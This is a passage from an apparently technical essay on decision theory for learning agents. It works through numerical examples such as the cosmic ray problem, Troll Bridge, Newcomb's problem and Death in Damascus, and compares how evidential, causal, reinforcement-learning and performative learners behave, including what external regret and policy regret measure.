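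To put numbers on this, suppose that at each step a fault occurs with probability 0.01 and makes the agent take b. Without a fault, the agent takes b with probability 0.001. Action b pays 1 if there is no fault and −1 if there is one, while action a pays 0. Then

P(b) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099

P(fault | b) = 0.01 / 0.01099 ≈ 0.91

evidential value of b ≈ 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × (−1) = −0.82

causal value of b = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

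The evidential agent takes a, and its experience seems to support that choice. In 100,000 steps, it takes b about 1,000 times because of a fault and about 99 times without one, and its average reward on those steps is −0.82. These frequencies are accurate, but the agent wrongly treats −0.82 as an estimate of what it would get by choosing b. If it regularly chose b, it would average 0.98.

The evidential value of b depends on how readily the agent takes b when nothing is wrong:

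| Chance of b without a fault | P(fault \| b) | Evidential value of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.91 | −0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The value changes sign when the chance of taking b is about 0.0101. Below that threshold, the agent has reason to avoid b, so b stays rare and taking it remains a bad sign. Above it, the agent has reason to take b, and b becomes too common to be a bad sign. An agent that starts below the threshold loses about 0.99 per step compared with one that starts above it.

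More experience doesn't help, because faults at different steps are independent. Taking a at step 1 only shows that there was no fault at step 1. The probability of a fault at step 2 is still 0.01, whatever the history, so b is again worth −0.82. If the fault were instead a permanent defect, present from the start with probability 0.01, the agent would recover after one step. At the first step, b would be worth −0.82 and the agent would take a. But a defective agent would have taken b, so the agent would then know that it isn't defective, and b would be worth 1 from the second step on. The learner that was unsure whether it was shy or bold recovered in a similar way.

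The tickle defence may help if a fault bypasses deliberation altogether. An agent that notices itself weighing a against b then knows that no fault has occurred, so b is worth 1. The defence fails if the fault corrupts the deliberation itself, or leaves the agent with only the impression of having deliberated. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the problem to conditioning itself, because a conditional probability reflects whatever might in fact cause the action, which can be irrelevant to what would happen if the agent chose it.

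The causal agent does better here only because its model includes the fault as a cause of the action. The merging construction produces another model that fits the same record, in which b simply yields −1 about nine times in ten. If the causal agent gives this model weight w, it values b at about 0.98 − 1.8w and refuses b when w is above 0.54.

If faults affect only the movement, an evidential agent might try to escape by conditioning on its decision instead of its movement. The probability of a fault given a decision to take b is then 0.01. But if the agent's rule always selects a, the event "the rule selects b" has probability 0, so the probability of a fault conditional on that event is undefined.

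### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. It lives in a deterministic world, knows its own source code, and is certain that it will take the five. Its evidential value for taking the ten is the probability-weighted reward from cases where it takes the ten, divided by the probability of those cases, which is 0/0. Jessica Taylor points out in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* that what the agent does then depends on details of its decision procedure. If the procedure fills in a low number, the agent takes the five, as it was certain it would.

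The same thing can happen to a learner whose beliefs come from a betting market, as in logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Suppose a rich trader keeps betting that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten. The market refunds the bet if the agent takes the five. The bet lowers the estimated value of the ten, so the agent takes the five, and the trader gets the money back in time for the next round. Traders with better judgment can't profit from the error, because their bets on the ten are refunded too.

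A causal agent sets its action by intervention, so its estimates are always defined, and it takes the ten-dollar bill. Taylor sees a difficulty for this agent too. If it always takes the ten, then the imagined world in which it takes the five violates a physical law, and that violation might have consequences beyond the choice of bill.

Even a tiny probability of taking the ten can also correct the evidential agent's mistake. If that probability is one in a million, taking the ten contributes 10 × 10⁻⁶ to the expected reward, and dividing by the probability gives a conditional value of 10. Everitt and colleagues' requirement that every action have a positive probability therefore solves the problem as stated. But the conditional value also depends on why the agent might take the ten. If it does so only when a fault also makes it set fire to the money, the conditional value is well defined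 but equal to 0. Soares and Fallenstein introduced their cosmic-ray example to make this point.

### Troll Bridge

In the cosmic ray problem, real faults occur at some rate. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a case, credited to Sam Eisenstat, in which an agent can reach the same position through its own reasoning, without any fault ever occurring.

An agent must decide whether to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. *Musings on Exploration* assigns a reward of 1 to crossing safely, 0.5 to staying, and 0 to crossing if the troll blows up the bridge. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and takes the action for which it can prove the highest reward. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, meaning that PA proves a contradiction. Almost every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so the bridge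 should be safe.

Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, its reward is 0". The agent can argue as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves P. The agent can also prove that staying is worth 0.5, so it has a reason to stay.
2. If it crossed anyway, PA must also have proved that crossing brings a higher reward. Together with the fact that the agent crosses, which PA could verify, the two proofs contradict each other. So PA would be inconsistent.
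3. In that case the troll would blow up the bridge and the reward would be 0, which is what P states.
4. PA therefore proves "if PA proves P, then P". Löb's theorem says that whenever PA proves this about a statement, it also proves the statement. So PA proves P, and the agent stays.

The agent gets 0.5 instead of 1. It never crosses, so nothing contradicts P. P is true, but only in the sense that an if-then statement counts as true when its first part is false.

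Demski compares this to the smoking lesion, the standard version of the kitten problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. In both cases, an internal defect would push the agent towards an action, and the agent avoids the action because it would be a sign of the defect. He objects that the agent deciding whether to cross uses "a troublingly circular argument" to conclude that crossing would be a sign of its own insanity. An agent that doesn't derive its counterfactuals from proofs of this kind can cross, but it needs another source of sensible counterfactuals.

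### Optimism

An optimistic agent plans as if the most favourable hypothesis it still considers were true. Leike and Hutter name optimism as one remedy for bad priors, along with adding an exploration component to AIXI. In the example with the twins, an optimist plans for the friendly world however little weight it gives that world, so it pulls b and gets 1.

If the agent has a finite number N of deterministic hypotheses and one is true, its favoured hypothesis can predict wrongly at most N − 1 times, and no false belief can keep the agent from a better action forever. As long as the favoured hypothesis predicts correctly, the agent gets the reward it expects, which is at least as much as the true hypothesis offers. When a prediction fails, the agent discards at least one hypothesis. However, the guarantee doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses through a wrong prediction. If the twin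 is the real world, the optimist pulls b at the first step and gets 0 from then on.

Optimism also solves the five-and-ten problem if the agent assigns a high value to actions whose value is undefined. It helps much less with the cosmic ray problem, where the agent may have only a single, correct hypothesis about the environment and its faults, and so no more optimistic hypothesis to act on. An agent that has proved P can't be optimistic about crossing the bridge without disregarding its proof.

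### Conditional oracles

Taylor's solution to the five-and-ten problem keeps conditional probabilities but restricts which beliefs an agent may have about actions it never takes. A conditional oracle compares the agent's chances of winning given each of two actions. In the five-and-ten problem, let the agent win if it takes the ten and lose if it takes the five. To avoid dividing by 0, the oracle compares two products:

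P(win and ten) × P(five) with P(win and five) × P(ten)

If the agent never takes the ten, both products are 0 and the oracle may give either answer, so the bad outcome remains possible. If it takes the ten with probability 0.001, the products are 0.000999 and 0, and the oracle must favour the ten.

Taylor therefore considers probability distributions that give every possible oracle some chance of being used, so that the agent has some chance of taking either action. She accepts a distribution at the boundary, where some chances are 0, only if sequences of these mixed distributions converge to it. She proves that at least one acceptable distribution gives accurate answers about itself, and that under every such distribution the agent takes the ten. Her approach resembles trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, which requires strategies to remain sensible when players make very rare mistakes.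 The agent never has to explore, because the small probabilities appear only in the definition.

When there are more than two actions, Taylor splits the choice into a chain of decisions, each between taking one action and passing control to the next stage. This works for choosing among bills of 5, 10 and 15 dollars, but according to a later note on her post, it sometimes fails. She left open what the agent can be guaranteed in single-player problems generally, and whether the agent fails on a version of Troll Bridge.

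The cosmic ray problem shows a limit of the approach. If faults strike outside the program, the agent can condition on the program's output. A tiny chance of selecting b is then enough to reveal that b is worth 0.98. But suppose the fault changes the output itself. If the agent selects b with a tiny probability δ when there is no fault, the evidential value of b is

(0.99δ − 0.01) / (0.99δ + 0.01)

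which approaches −1 as δ approaches 0. Refusing b therefore passes Taylor's test. Her method supplies a value where there was none, and here there already was one.

### Forced exploration

The most familiar remedy is to sometimes choose at random among all the actions, and it works quickly against the dogmatic prior. An agent that pulls b on a random 5 per cent of steps will first do so within 20 steps on average, and in the friendly world the first reward rules out the twin. In the twin, pulling b would be fatal, as any forced exploration is in a world with real traps.

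In the cosmic ray problem, taking b on 5 per cent of fault-free steps raises b's evidential value from −0.82 to about 0.66. The agent then prefers b and takes it regularly, which raises the value to 0.98. This happens only if the agent explores b more often than faults occur. If it explored b on 0.5 per cent of fault-free steps, b's evidential value would still be −0.34. A larger loss requires more exploration. If b paid −50 with a fault, its causal value would still be positive, at 0.49, but its evidential value would stay negative until the agent took b on more than half of all fault-free steps.

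The remedy also relies on pooling exploratory and deliberate actions. If the agent knows whether it is exploring, it can evaluate b separately for steps when it isn't. On those steps, b still almost always comes from a fault and is worth −0.82. The good results from exploration change the agent's mind only if it assumes that choosing b deliberately would turn out like choosing it at random.

*Musings on Exploration* describes a version of Troll Bridge in which this assumption is false. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as an exploratory step. Suppose the agent crosses at random on 5 per cent of steps and otherwise stays. Every crossing it has recorded earned 0, so it values crossing at 0 and staying at 0.5. It averages 0.475 per step, but would average 0.95 if it crossed deliberately on the other 95 per cent. If it kept separate records for exploratory and deliberate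 crossings, it would have no data on deliberate ones and would have to rely on its prior. The agent can't tell from exploratory data alone whether it is in a case like this, where pooling hurts, or one like the cosmic-ray case, where pooling helps.

*Musings on Exploration* doesn't treat this as a good argument against evidential theory in particular, because some analogue plausibly affects almost any agent. That seems right, since a causal learner that trusted its random crossings as a fair experiment would also conclude that crossing is worth 0. Optimism may not get around the troll either. Taylor counts at least one form of optimism as a type of exploration, and the outcome for an optimist would depend on whether the troll does too.

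Exploratory actions can be unrepresentative even without a troll. If a reward lies at the end of a path of ten unusual actions, an agent that takes each of them at random with probability 0.05 completes the path about once in 10¹³ attempts. The rest of the time it takes a step or two and returns to its usual actions, so it learns the value of starting the path without finishing it.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows an agent's habits perfectly but can't foresee its random exploration. While the agent habitually takes one box, the predictor fills the opaque box, and occasionally taking both boxes at random earns $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The agent learns to take both. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and occasionally taking only that box earns nothing instead of $1,000. So even an evidential learner settles on taking both boxes and earns $1,000 a round.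 If the predictor could also foresee the exploration, randomly taking one box would earn $1,000,000 and randomly taking both would earn $1,000, so the same learner would settle on one box.

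## Learners that value single actions when the environment predicts them

A predictor that knows an agent's policy but can't foresee its random choices responds to the policy, not to the action the agent happens to take. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied how ordinary reinforcement learning behaves in such cases in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Their opening example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between driving carefully and driving more aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it chose, so they treat it the same either way, and its record will probably show that careful driving is worth the extra travel time. But once many such cars drive carefully and other drivers know it, they start to cut the cars off. Journeys then take much longer than they did when the car chose at random, and careful driving loses some of its safety benefit.

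### Newcomblike decision processes

A Newcomblike decision process (NDP), as Bell and colleagues define it, is a Markov decision process in which the next state and the reward can also depend on the agent's policy, including the probabilities of actions the agent didn't take. The environment can respond to the policy in any way, whereas most of game theory assumes that players respond rationally. Most of the results assume that the process is continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy changes the environment's behaviour only slightly. Bell and colleagues think this is often realistic, because even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to estimate the action probabilities by running the code many times.

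The learners they study keep a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. It estimates the discounted reward the learner will get if it takes a in s and then follows its policy. One common rule for updating the estimate, Q-learning, is

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · (highest Q-value in the next state)]

where r is the reward and α is the learning rate. The examples below have a single state and γ = 0, so the estimate just moves towards the latest reward. With α = 0.1, a reward of 10 moves an estimate of 5 to 5.5. If α is instead 1 divided by the number of times the learner has taken the action, the Q-value is the average of all the rewards that followed it.

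The learner also needs a rule for turning Q-values into a policy. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random. A softmax learner takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where β is the temperature. If two actions have Q-values of 5 and 4, the softmax learner takes the better one with probability 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.1. Normally ε or β shrinks towards 0, so the learner explores less and less.

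### Why taking both boxes always looks better

Bell and colleagues use small payoffs for Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. The expected rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 5 + 10p

the policy as a whole: p · 10p + (1 − p) · (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

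| Probability of one-boxing | One box pays | Both boxes pay | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Always taking one box is the best policy, and it earns 10 per round. But whatever the probability p of taking one box, taking both pays 5 more, so a learner that compares the two actions has a reason to lower p, even though both actions pay less as p falls. If the learner keeps exploring and its policy converges, p converges to 0 and the learner earns 5 per round.

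The outcome changes if the predictor guesses the action itself with a fixed accuracy. With an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box pays 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average and taking both pays 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6, whatever the policy is. The problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, and the same learner takes one box. With these payoffs, it does so whenever the accuracy is above 0.75. Similarly, in experiments reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016), unmodified learning algorithms facing Newcomb's problem ended up with the choice that maximises expected utility.

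Most philosophical versions of the problem have this kind of predictor, and assume that the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor doesn't foresee. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can at least choose pseudo-randomly, and anyone who knows its source code may still be able to work out the probability of each choice.

### Ratifiability

In philosophers' terms, two-boxing is ratifiable here and one-boxing is not. According to ratificationism, a decision is irrational if, given that decision, some act other than the one it selects would have a higher expected utility. In an NDP, the policy corresponds to the decision and the sampled action to the act. Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if, in each state, every action it takes with positive probability is the best available given that the agent follows that policy.

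Whether an act is ratifiable depends on what the agent thinks the act can affect. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player first chooses boxes and then bets on whether the predictor was right. If the predictor simulates the player so closely that the player can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, the only ratifiable strategy of the four is to take one box and bet that the predictor was right. This is because the player might be the simulation, in which case its choice could determine whether the box is filled. Bell and colleagues' learner is never in this position, because it always acts after the prediction.

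Their main theorem applies to learners that are greedy in the limit and whose Q-values are accurate in the limit. Greedy in the limit means that the probability of taking an action with nearly the highest Q-value tends to 1. Accurate in the limit means that if the policy converges, the Q-values converge to the true values under the limiting policy. If the policy of such a learner converges, the limiting policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. In a continuous NDP, Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA satisfy the accuracy condition if the learner keeps its Q-values in a table, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and lowers its learning rates at a suitable speed.

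To prove this, suppose the limiting policy sometimes took an action worth 1 less than the best one. Eventually every Q-value would be within 0.25 of its true value, so this action's Q-value would be at least 0.5 below the highest. A greedy learner would then take the action with a probability tending to 0, so the limiting policy couldn't take it.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy that is ratifiable in every state is also optimal, which is why this way of learning works well there. In an NDP, the optimal policy may not be ratifiable, and a ratifiable policy may be far from optimal. There can also be several ratifiable policies. Suppose two players each choose a or b, and each gets a reward of 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. If the other player samples from the same policy as the agent, which takes a with probability x, then the expected reward is 2x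 for a and 1 − x for b. Always taking a, always taking b, and taking a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, with expected rewards of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively. The theorem doesn't determine which of these policies a learner will find.

Every continuous NDP has at least one ratifiable policy. To prove this, Bell and colleagues hold the environment's response to a policy π fixed, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, and map π to the set of policies that are optimal in that process. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some policy belongs to the set it is mapped to, which makes it ratifiable.

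### Stopping exploration early

If a learner stops trying some actions, its Q-values for them may stay wrong, and the theorem then shows only that the limit is weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes have the same true value. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, because it takes only one action in each state. A learner that stops trying two-boxing early enough can therefore settle on one box and earn 10 because of a false belief about two-boxing.

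Ignorance is less helpful in another of Bell and colleagues' examples. There are two actions, and p is the probability of the first. The rewards are

first action: 1 − 100 · (p − ½)²

second action: −100 · (p − ½)²

The environment heavily penalises any policy that isn't close to an even mixture. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5. But the first action always earns 1 more than the second, so this policy isn't even weakly ratifiable. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take the first action every time, which earns 1 − 25 = −24. A learner that stops exploring early could also settle on the second action and earn −25. Increasing the penalty can make these losses arbitrarily large, so ratifiability alone doesn't limit how badly a learner can do.

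### Death in Damascus

Sometimes the optimal policy is ratifiable. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, fleeing carries no penalty, survival is worth 10, and Death reads the agent's policy. If the agent flees to Aleppo with probability x, Death goes there with the same probability. Staying in Damascus then has expected value 10x, fleeing has 10(1 − x), and the policy as a whole has 20x(1 − x). Always staying and always fleeing both have expected value 0, while choosing by a fair coin flip has 5. The coin flip is also the only ratifiable policy, because the two cities are equally good only at x = ½. Unlike every Markov decision process, this problem has no deterministic optimal policy.

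An ε-greedy learner with a shrinking ε can't converge here. It always gives one city a probability of 1 − ε, so it never chooses between the two with nearly equal probabilities. It can visit them equally often over time, but Death's prediction depends on the learner's current probabilities, not their long-run average. With ε = 0.01, the learner earns 20 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.2 per round.

A softmax learner can mix fleeing and staying, but at high temperatures any such learner mixes them evenly. To test whether the learner finds the right mixture, Bell and colleagues made the problem asymmetric, so that the right mixture is uneven. They raised the reward for meeting Death in Aleppo from 0 to 5. If x is the probability of fleeing, the expected reward is then 10 − 5x for fleeing and 10x for staying. These are equal at x = 2/3, which is both the only ratifiable policy and the optimal one. It earns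 about 6.67, compared with 5 for always fleeing.

They lowered the temperature as n^(−c), where n is the step number, and varied c. They counted a run as successful if the Q-value of fleeing was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps, a threshold that separates the mixture from always fleeing. They ran 20,000 trials for each value of c that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, near a kink in the success curve at c = 0.5. The learner converged reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough.

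Fast cooling is a problem because a learner at low temperature reacts strongly to tiny differences in Q-values. It flees with probability 2/3 when its Q-value for fleeing exceeds its Q-value for staying by β · ln 2, where β is the temperature. At step 5,000, that difference is about 0.054 if c = 0.3, but only about 0.01 if c = 0.5. Chance errors in an average shrink roughly as n^(−½), which may explain why the kink is at 0.5. If the temperature falls faster than the errors do, a run of bad luck can make the learner permanently stop choosing a city. With Q-values of 5 for fleeing and 4 for staying, and a temperature of 0.05, the learner stays about once in 500 million steps. It has in effect stopped exploring, so it can settle on always fleeing, which is only weakly ratifiable.

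### The Repellor Problem

Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, in which a softmax learner almost surely never converges even though a ratifiable policy exists. There are three actions in a circle. If the learner takes them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the expected reward of action i is

pᵢ₊₁ + 4 · 13³ · pᵢ · (p₁ − ¼)(p₂ − ¼)(p₃ − ¼)

where the action after the third is the first, and the second term counts only if all three probabilities are at least ¼. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take each action with probability 1/3.

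Near that policy, the second term is roughly 5pᵢ, so an action's reward is higher the more often the learner takes it. If the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the rewards are about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The learner learns that the first action is best and takes it more often, which moves it away from the even mixture. Once one of the probabilities drops below ¼, only the first term is left, and each action's reward is the probability of the next action in the circle. When the learner mostly takes the first action, the third is therefore best. Once it mostly takes the third, the second is best, and after that the first again.

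The theorem requires the learner to explore forever and to use the same learning rate for all actions, and the rewards must be random enough that no two Q-values are ever equal. The policy must also become increasingly sensitive to differences in Q-values, as a softmax policy does when its temperature tends to 0. By the earlier theorem, the policy could converge only to the even mixture, and the differences between the Q-values would then have to tend to 0. But close to the even mixture these differences grow on average, and the randomness of the rewards keeps disturbing them, so with probability 1 they don't tend to 0.

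### How often a restless learner takes each action

The share of steps on which the learner takes each action may converge even if its policy never settles. Bell and colleagues prove three constraints on these shares. The constraints apply to single-state problems when the learner's exploration tends to 0 and its policy is always close to deterministic, as with ε-greedy. An action's solo value is what it pays when the agent takes it with certainty. In Newcomb's problem, the solo values are 10 for taking one box and 5 for taking both.

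First, all actions with a positive long-run share must have the same solo value, because otherwise the learner would eventually drop the worse ones. Second, if several actions have a positive share, then while the agent is following any one of them, some other action must do at least as well. Otherwise the learner would at some point stay with the action it is following permanently.

The third constraint applies to an action that has a share of 0 but that the learner keeps exploring. If the learner does nearly all of this exploration while following its usual policies, the action must either yield no more reward than the usual actions when explored from at least one of those policies, or have a lower solo value than they do.

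In Newcomb's problem, these results allow one-boxing to have a share of 1, which the convergence theorem might seem to exclude. The third constraint permits this because two-boxing has the lower solo value. The first constraint rules out a lasting mixture of the two actions because 10 and 5 differ.

For example, suppose a learner explores very rarely, uses average rewards as its Q-values, and breaks ties in favour of one box. After taking one box many times, it estimates that action's value at about 10. Its first random two-boxing earns 15, so at the next step it takes both boxes deliberately. The predictor foresees this, and the learner gets 5. Its average for two-boxing is now (15 + 5)/2 = 10, so it returns to one box. The next random two-boxing raises the average to 35/3 ≈ 11.7, and the deliberate two-boxing that follows lowers it to 40/4 = 10.

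This pattern continues, with the learner deliberately two-boxing about once for each time it does so at random. As exploration becomes rarer, its share of one-boxing tends to 1 and its average reward tends to 10. Its policy never converges, because it keeps switching to two-boxing for a step or so. If early bad luck had left it preferring both boxes, with an estimate for one-boxing below 5, it would have kept taking both and earned 5. The learner's long-run reward can therefore depend on its first few rounds and on how long they affect its estimates.

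In asymmetric Death in Damascus, the same constraints hurt the ε-greedy learner. The solo values are 5 for fleeing and 0 for staying, so it can't settle on a mixture of the two. It can't stay nearly all the time either, because fleeing is better whether the learner does it rarely or usually. If its shares converge, it nearly always flees and earns about 5, while a slowly cooled softmax learner earns 6.67.

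### Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors

Bell and colleagues think that in some problems not even the shares converge. Their candidate is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always uses the learner's own probabilities, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Playing rock pays the probability of scissors minus ten times the probability of paper. The policy as a whole earns

−9 · (rock × paper + paper × scissors + scissors × rock)

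where each word stands for the probability of that move. The best policies always play the same move. They draw every game and earn 0. None of them is ratifiable, since against an opponent that always plays rock, paper would earn 1. The only ratifiable policy is the even mixture, which earns −3, and no policy earns less. The only policy to which a fully exploring learner could converge is therefore the worst one available.

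The experiments suggest that learners don't converge to it. Bell and colleagues plotted five runs of a softmax learner with a temperature of 1/log t and five runs of an ε-greedy learner with ε fixed at 0.01. The ε-greedy learners cycled through favourite moves, and each cycle tended to take longer than the last. A learner that has mostly played rock comes to prefer paper, but the longer its history, the more new games it needs to change its averages. Bell and colleagues also mapped the expected direction of change for the ε-greedy learner and found no point that seemed to attract it. They conjecture that neither slowly cooled softmax policies nor the move frequencies of ε-greedy learners converge in this game.

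The ε-greedy learner does better by failing to converge. At any moment it plays the action it currently values most with probability 0.99, so it loses only about 0.09 per game instead of the 3 it would lose if it converged. Learners that do converge do better in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a loss is worth −1. There, the even mixture is optimal against an opponent that knows the learner's policy and responds as well as possible, and some value-based learners find it.

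### In what sense these learners are causal

These learners have no model of causes, yet a learner that converges to taking both boxes behaves like a causal agent. This comes from the way it gets its data. As long as its policy stays at p, the opaque box is full with probability p, and a random draw that the predictor can't foresee decides what the learner takes. The action therefore gives no evidence about the contents:

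P(full | one box) = P(full | both boxes) = p

So each action's evidential value, given the policy, equals its causal value, as it does for an agent that chooses by tossing a coin.

When the predictor instead guesses the action, the action is evidence about what the box contains. The learner still records the average reward that followed each action, but those averages now reflect how the box's contents vary with the action, so the learner takes one box. A causal agent that knew the predictor's accuracy would take both boxes. The learner's method is evidential in both problems, and it agrees with causal theory only when the prediction doesn't vary with the action under a fixed policy.

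A learner whose policy keeps changing is harder to classify. The learner that nearly always takes one box values two-boxing at 10 because it averages rewards of 15 from random steps with rewards of 5 from deliberate ones. Under any fixed policy, the reward for two-boxing would still be 5 higher than for one-boxing. The learner's actions also correlate with the predictions in its record because its policy changed.

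### Learners that adjust the policy directly

Bell and colleagues left two other kinds of learner for later work. Model-based learners build a model of the environment and plan with it, while policy-gradient learners directly adjust action probabilities in whichever direction seems to increase reward. Researchers in performative reinforcement learning have since studied a related setting, in which deploying a policy π changes the environment to an ordinary Markov decision process M(π), as when a recommendation system changes its users' habits. Such an environment is an NDP. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in M(π), the environment it produces. In problems with one state, performative stability is the same as strong ratifiability.

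*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies repeated retraining, in which the learner finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, lets the environment change, and repeats. In Newcomb's problem, the learner takes both boxes after the first round of retraining. In symmetric Death in Damascus, simple retraining never converges. If the agent is slightly more likely to stay than to flee, Death is more likely to be in Damascus, so the next policy is to always flee, and the one after that is to always stay.

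*Performative Reinforcement Learning* therefore subtracts a penalty that favours mixing. When there is one state, the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared action probabilities. In this example, each retraining then moves the policy to the opposite side of an even mixture, at 10/λ times its previous distance. With λ = 20, the distance halves each time and the policy converges to the even mixture. With λ = 5, the distance doubles until the agent is again switching between staying with probability 1 and fleeing with probability 1. In general, the paper proves that, for a given λ, retraining converges to a stable policy of the penalised problem if the environment is not too sensitive to the policy.

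An ordinary policy-gradient learner also ends up taking both boxes. Let the predictor's response to p stay fixed while the learner considers changing its own probability to p′. The expected reward is

p′ · 10p + (1 − p′) · (5 + 10p) = 5 + 10p − 5p′

The ordinary gradient is therefore always −5, so increasing p′ seems to reduce reward, and the learner moves towards p = 0. But the predictor will respond to the change, so the true reward is 5 + 5p, which has a gradient of +5.

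A policy is locally stable if no improvement is visible in the states it visits, assuming that the agent otherwise behaves as before. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) proves that this holds exactly when the ordinary policy gradient, with the environment's response held fixed, offers no direction of improvement. For a single policy, local stability is the same as strong ratifiability in the states the policy visits.

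Global stability also requires that no completely different policy would do better in the same environment. Suppose an agent can leave a building for a reward of 1, or enter a second room where one action gives a reward of 3 and another gives 0. If its policy would choose the action that gives 0 in that room, leaving looks best, and the policy is locally stable. But a policy that entered the room and chose the other action would get 3.

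Mandal also considers mixtures of policies, where the agent draws a policy at the start of each episode and the environment responds to the one it drew. A mixture can be stable even when no single policy is. For example, suppose Death goes to Aleppo if the agent is more likely to flee than to stay, and otherwise to Damascus. This response is discontinuous, and no single policy is ratifiable. But the agent could choose with equal probability between a policy that flees with probability 0.499 and one that flees with probability 0.501. Death would then be in each city half the time, and the agent would earn 4.99, while no fixed alternative would earn more than 5 against the same responses.

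Mandal gives an algorithm that produces such mixtures, and their local stability gap shrinks to 0 in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, no matter how abruptly the environment responds to the policy. No algorithm can guarantee global stability this generally, because in one of Mandal's examples every mixture falls short of it by at least a fixed amount. A second algorithm achieves global stability up to a small error if the transition probabilities vary only slightly across policies.

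A stable agent can still get low reward, because the gap compares it with alternatives while holding fixed the environment's response to the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the gap of any mixture is five times its average probability of one-boxing, so an algorithm that drives the gap to zero learns to take both boxes. The learner that kept returning to one box avoided this only because it never converged.

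*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) instead includes the environment's response in the gradient. To estimate how reward changes with the whole policy, the method compares the rewards of slightly different policies, each deployed in the environment it produces. In Newcomb's problem, a policy that one-boxes with probability 0.5 earns 7.5 and one that does so with probability 0.6 earns 8, so the estimated slope is 5 and the learner moves towards one-boxing.

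Chen and Huang prove that their method gets close to the optimal policy in polynomial time under strict conditions. The environment must respond smoothly to the policy, every policy must visit every state often enough, and the objective must include a bonus for randomising that is large relative to the environment's response. Such a bonus also changes which policy is optimal. If it equals the entropy of the policy with a weight of 1, the best policy in Newcomb's problem takes one box with probability 0.993 instead of 1.

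## Learners that value whole policies, and what counts as optimal

Chen and Huang's learner compares whole policies, while the learners that settle on two-boxing compare single actions. The two comparisons use different measures of regret, which favour opposite policies in Newcomb's problem.

### External regret and policy regret

External regret compares what the learner earned with what the best alternative would have earned if the environment had made the same moves. Policy regret also accounts for how the environment would have responded to the alternative. In the earlier example, the predictor reads the agent's probability p of taking one box, so taking one box pays 10p and taking both pays 5 + 10p.

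An agent that always takes only the opaque box earns 10 per round. The box was full every time, so taking both boxes against the same predictions would have earned 15, and the agent's external regret is 5 per round. Its policy regret is 0, because under a policy of always taking both, the opaque box would have been empty and the agent would have earned 5. An agent that always takes both boxes has an external regret of 0, because the opaque box was empty and taking it alone would have earned nothing. Its policy regret is 5 per round, because always taking only the opaque box would have earned 10.

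| Policy | Reward per round | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| One box with probability 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Always both boxes | 5 | 0 | 5 |

For any p, external regret is 5p per round and policy regret is 5(1 − p). They add up to 5, so no learner can make both totals grow more slowly than time. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) addresses whether a learner with no policy regret must also have no external regret. In Newcomb's problem, a learner with no policy regret must have external regret.

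*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent takes one box with probability p. Taking one box pays 1/4 + p/2, and taking both pays p/4 more. As p goes from 0 to 1, the expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.75. External regret is p²/4, so it rises too. An agent that minimises its external regret therefore minimises its expected reward.

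External regret resembles causal reasoning, since both hold the forecast fixed while the choice varies. Policy regret resembles the reasoning of an agent that intervenes on its own decision rule, on which the forecast depends. These comparisons are interpretations, not theorems, and the first fails for some predictors. If the predictor repeats the agent's last choice, the opaque box is full exactly when the agent took one box in the previous round. Each choice then causes the next round's forecast, so a causal agent that cares enough about the next round takes one box. Its external regret is still 5 per round. External regret therefore matches only a causal agent that considers just the current round's payoff.

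### An opponent that never forgets

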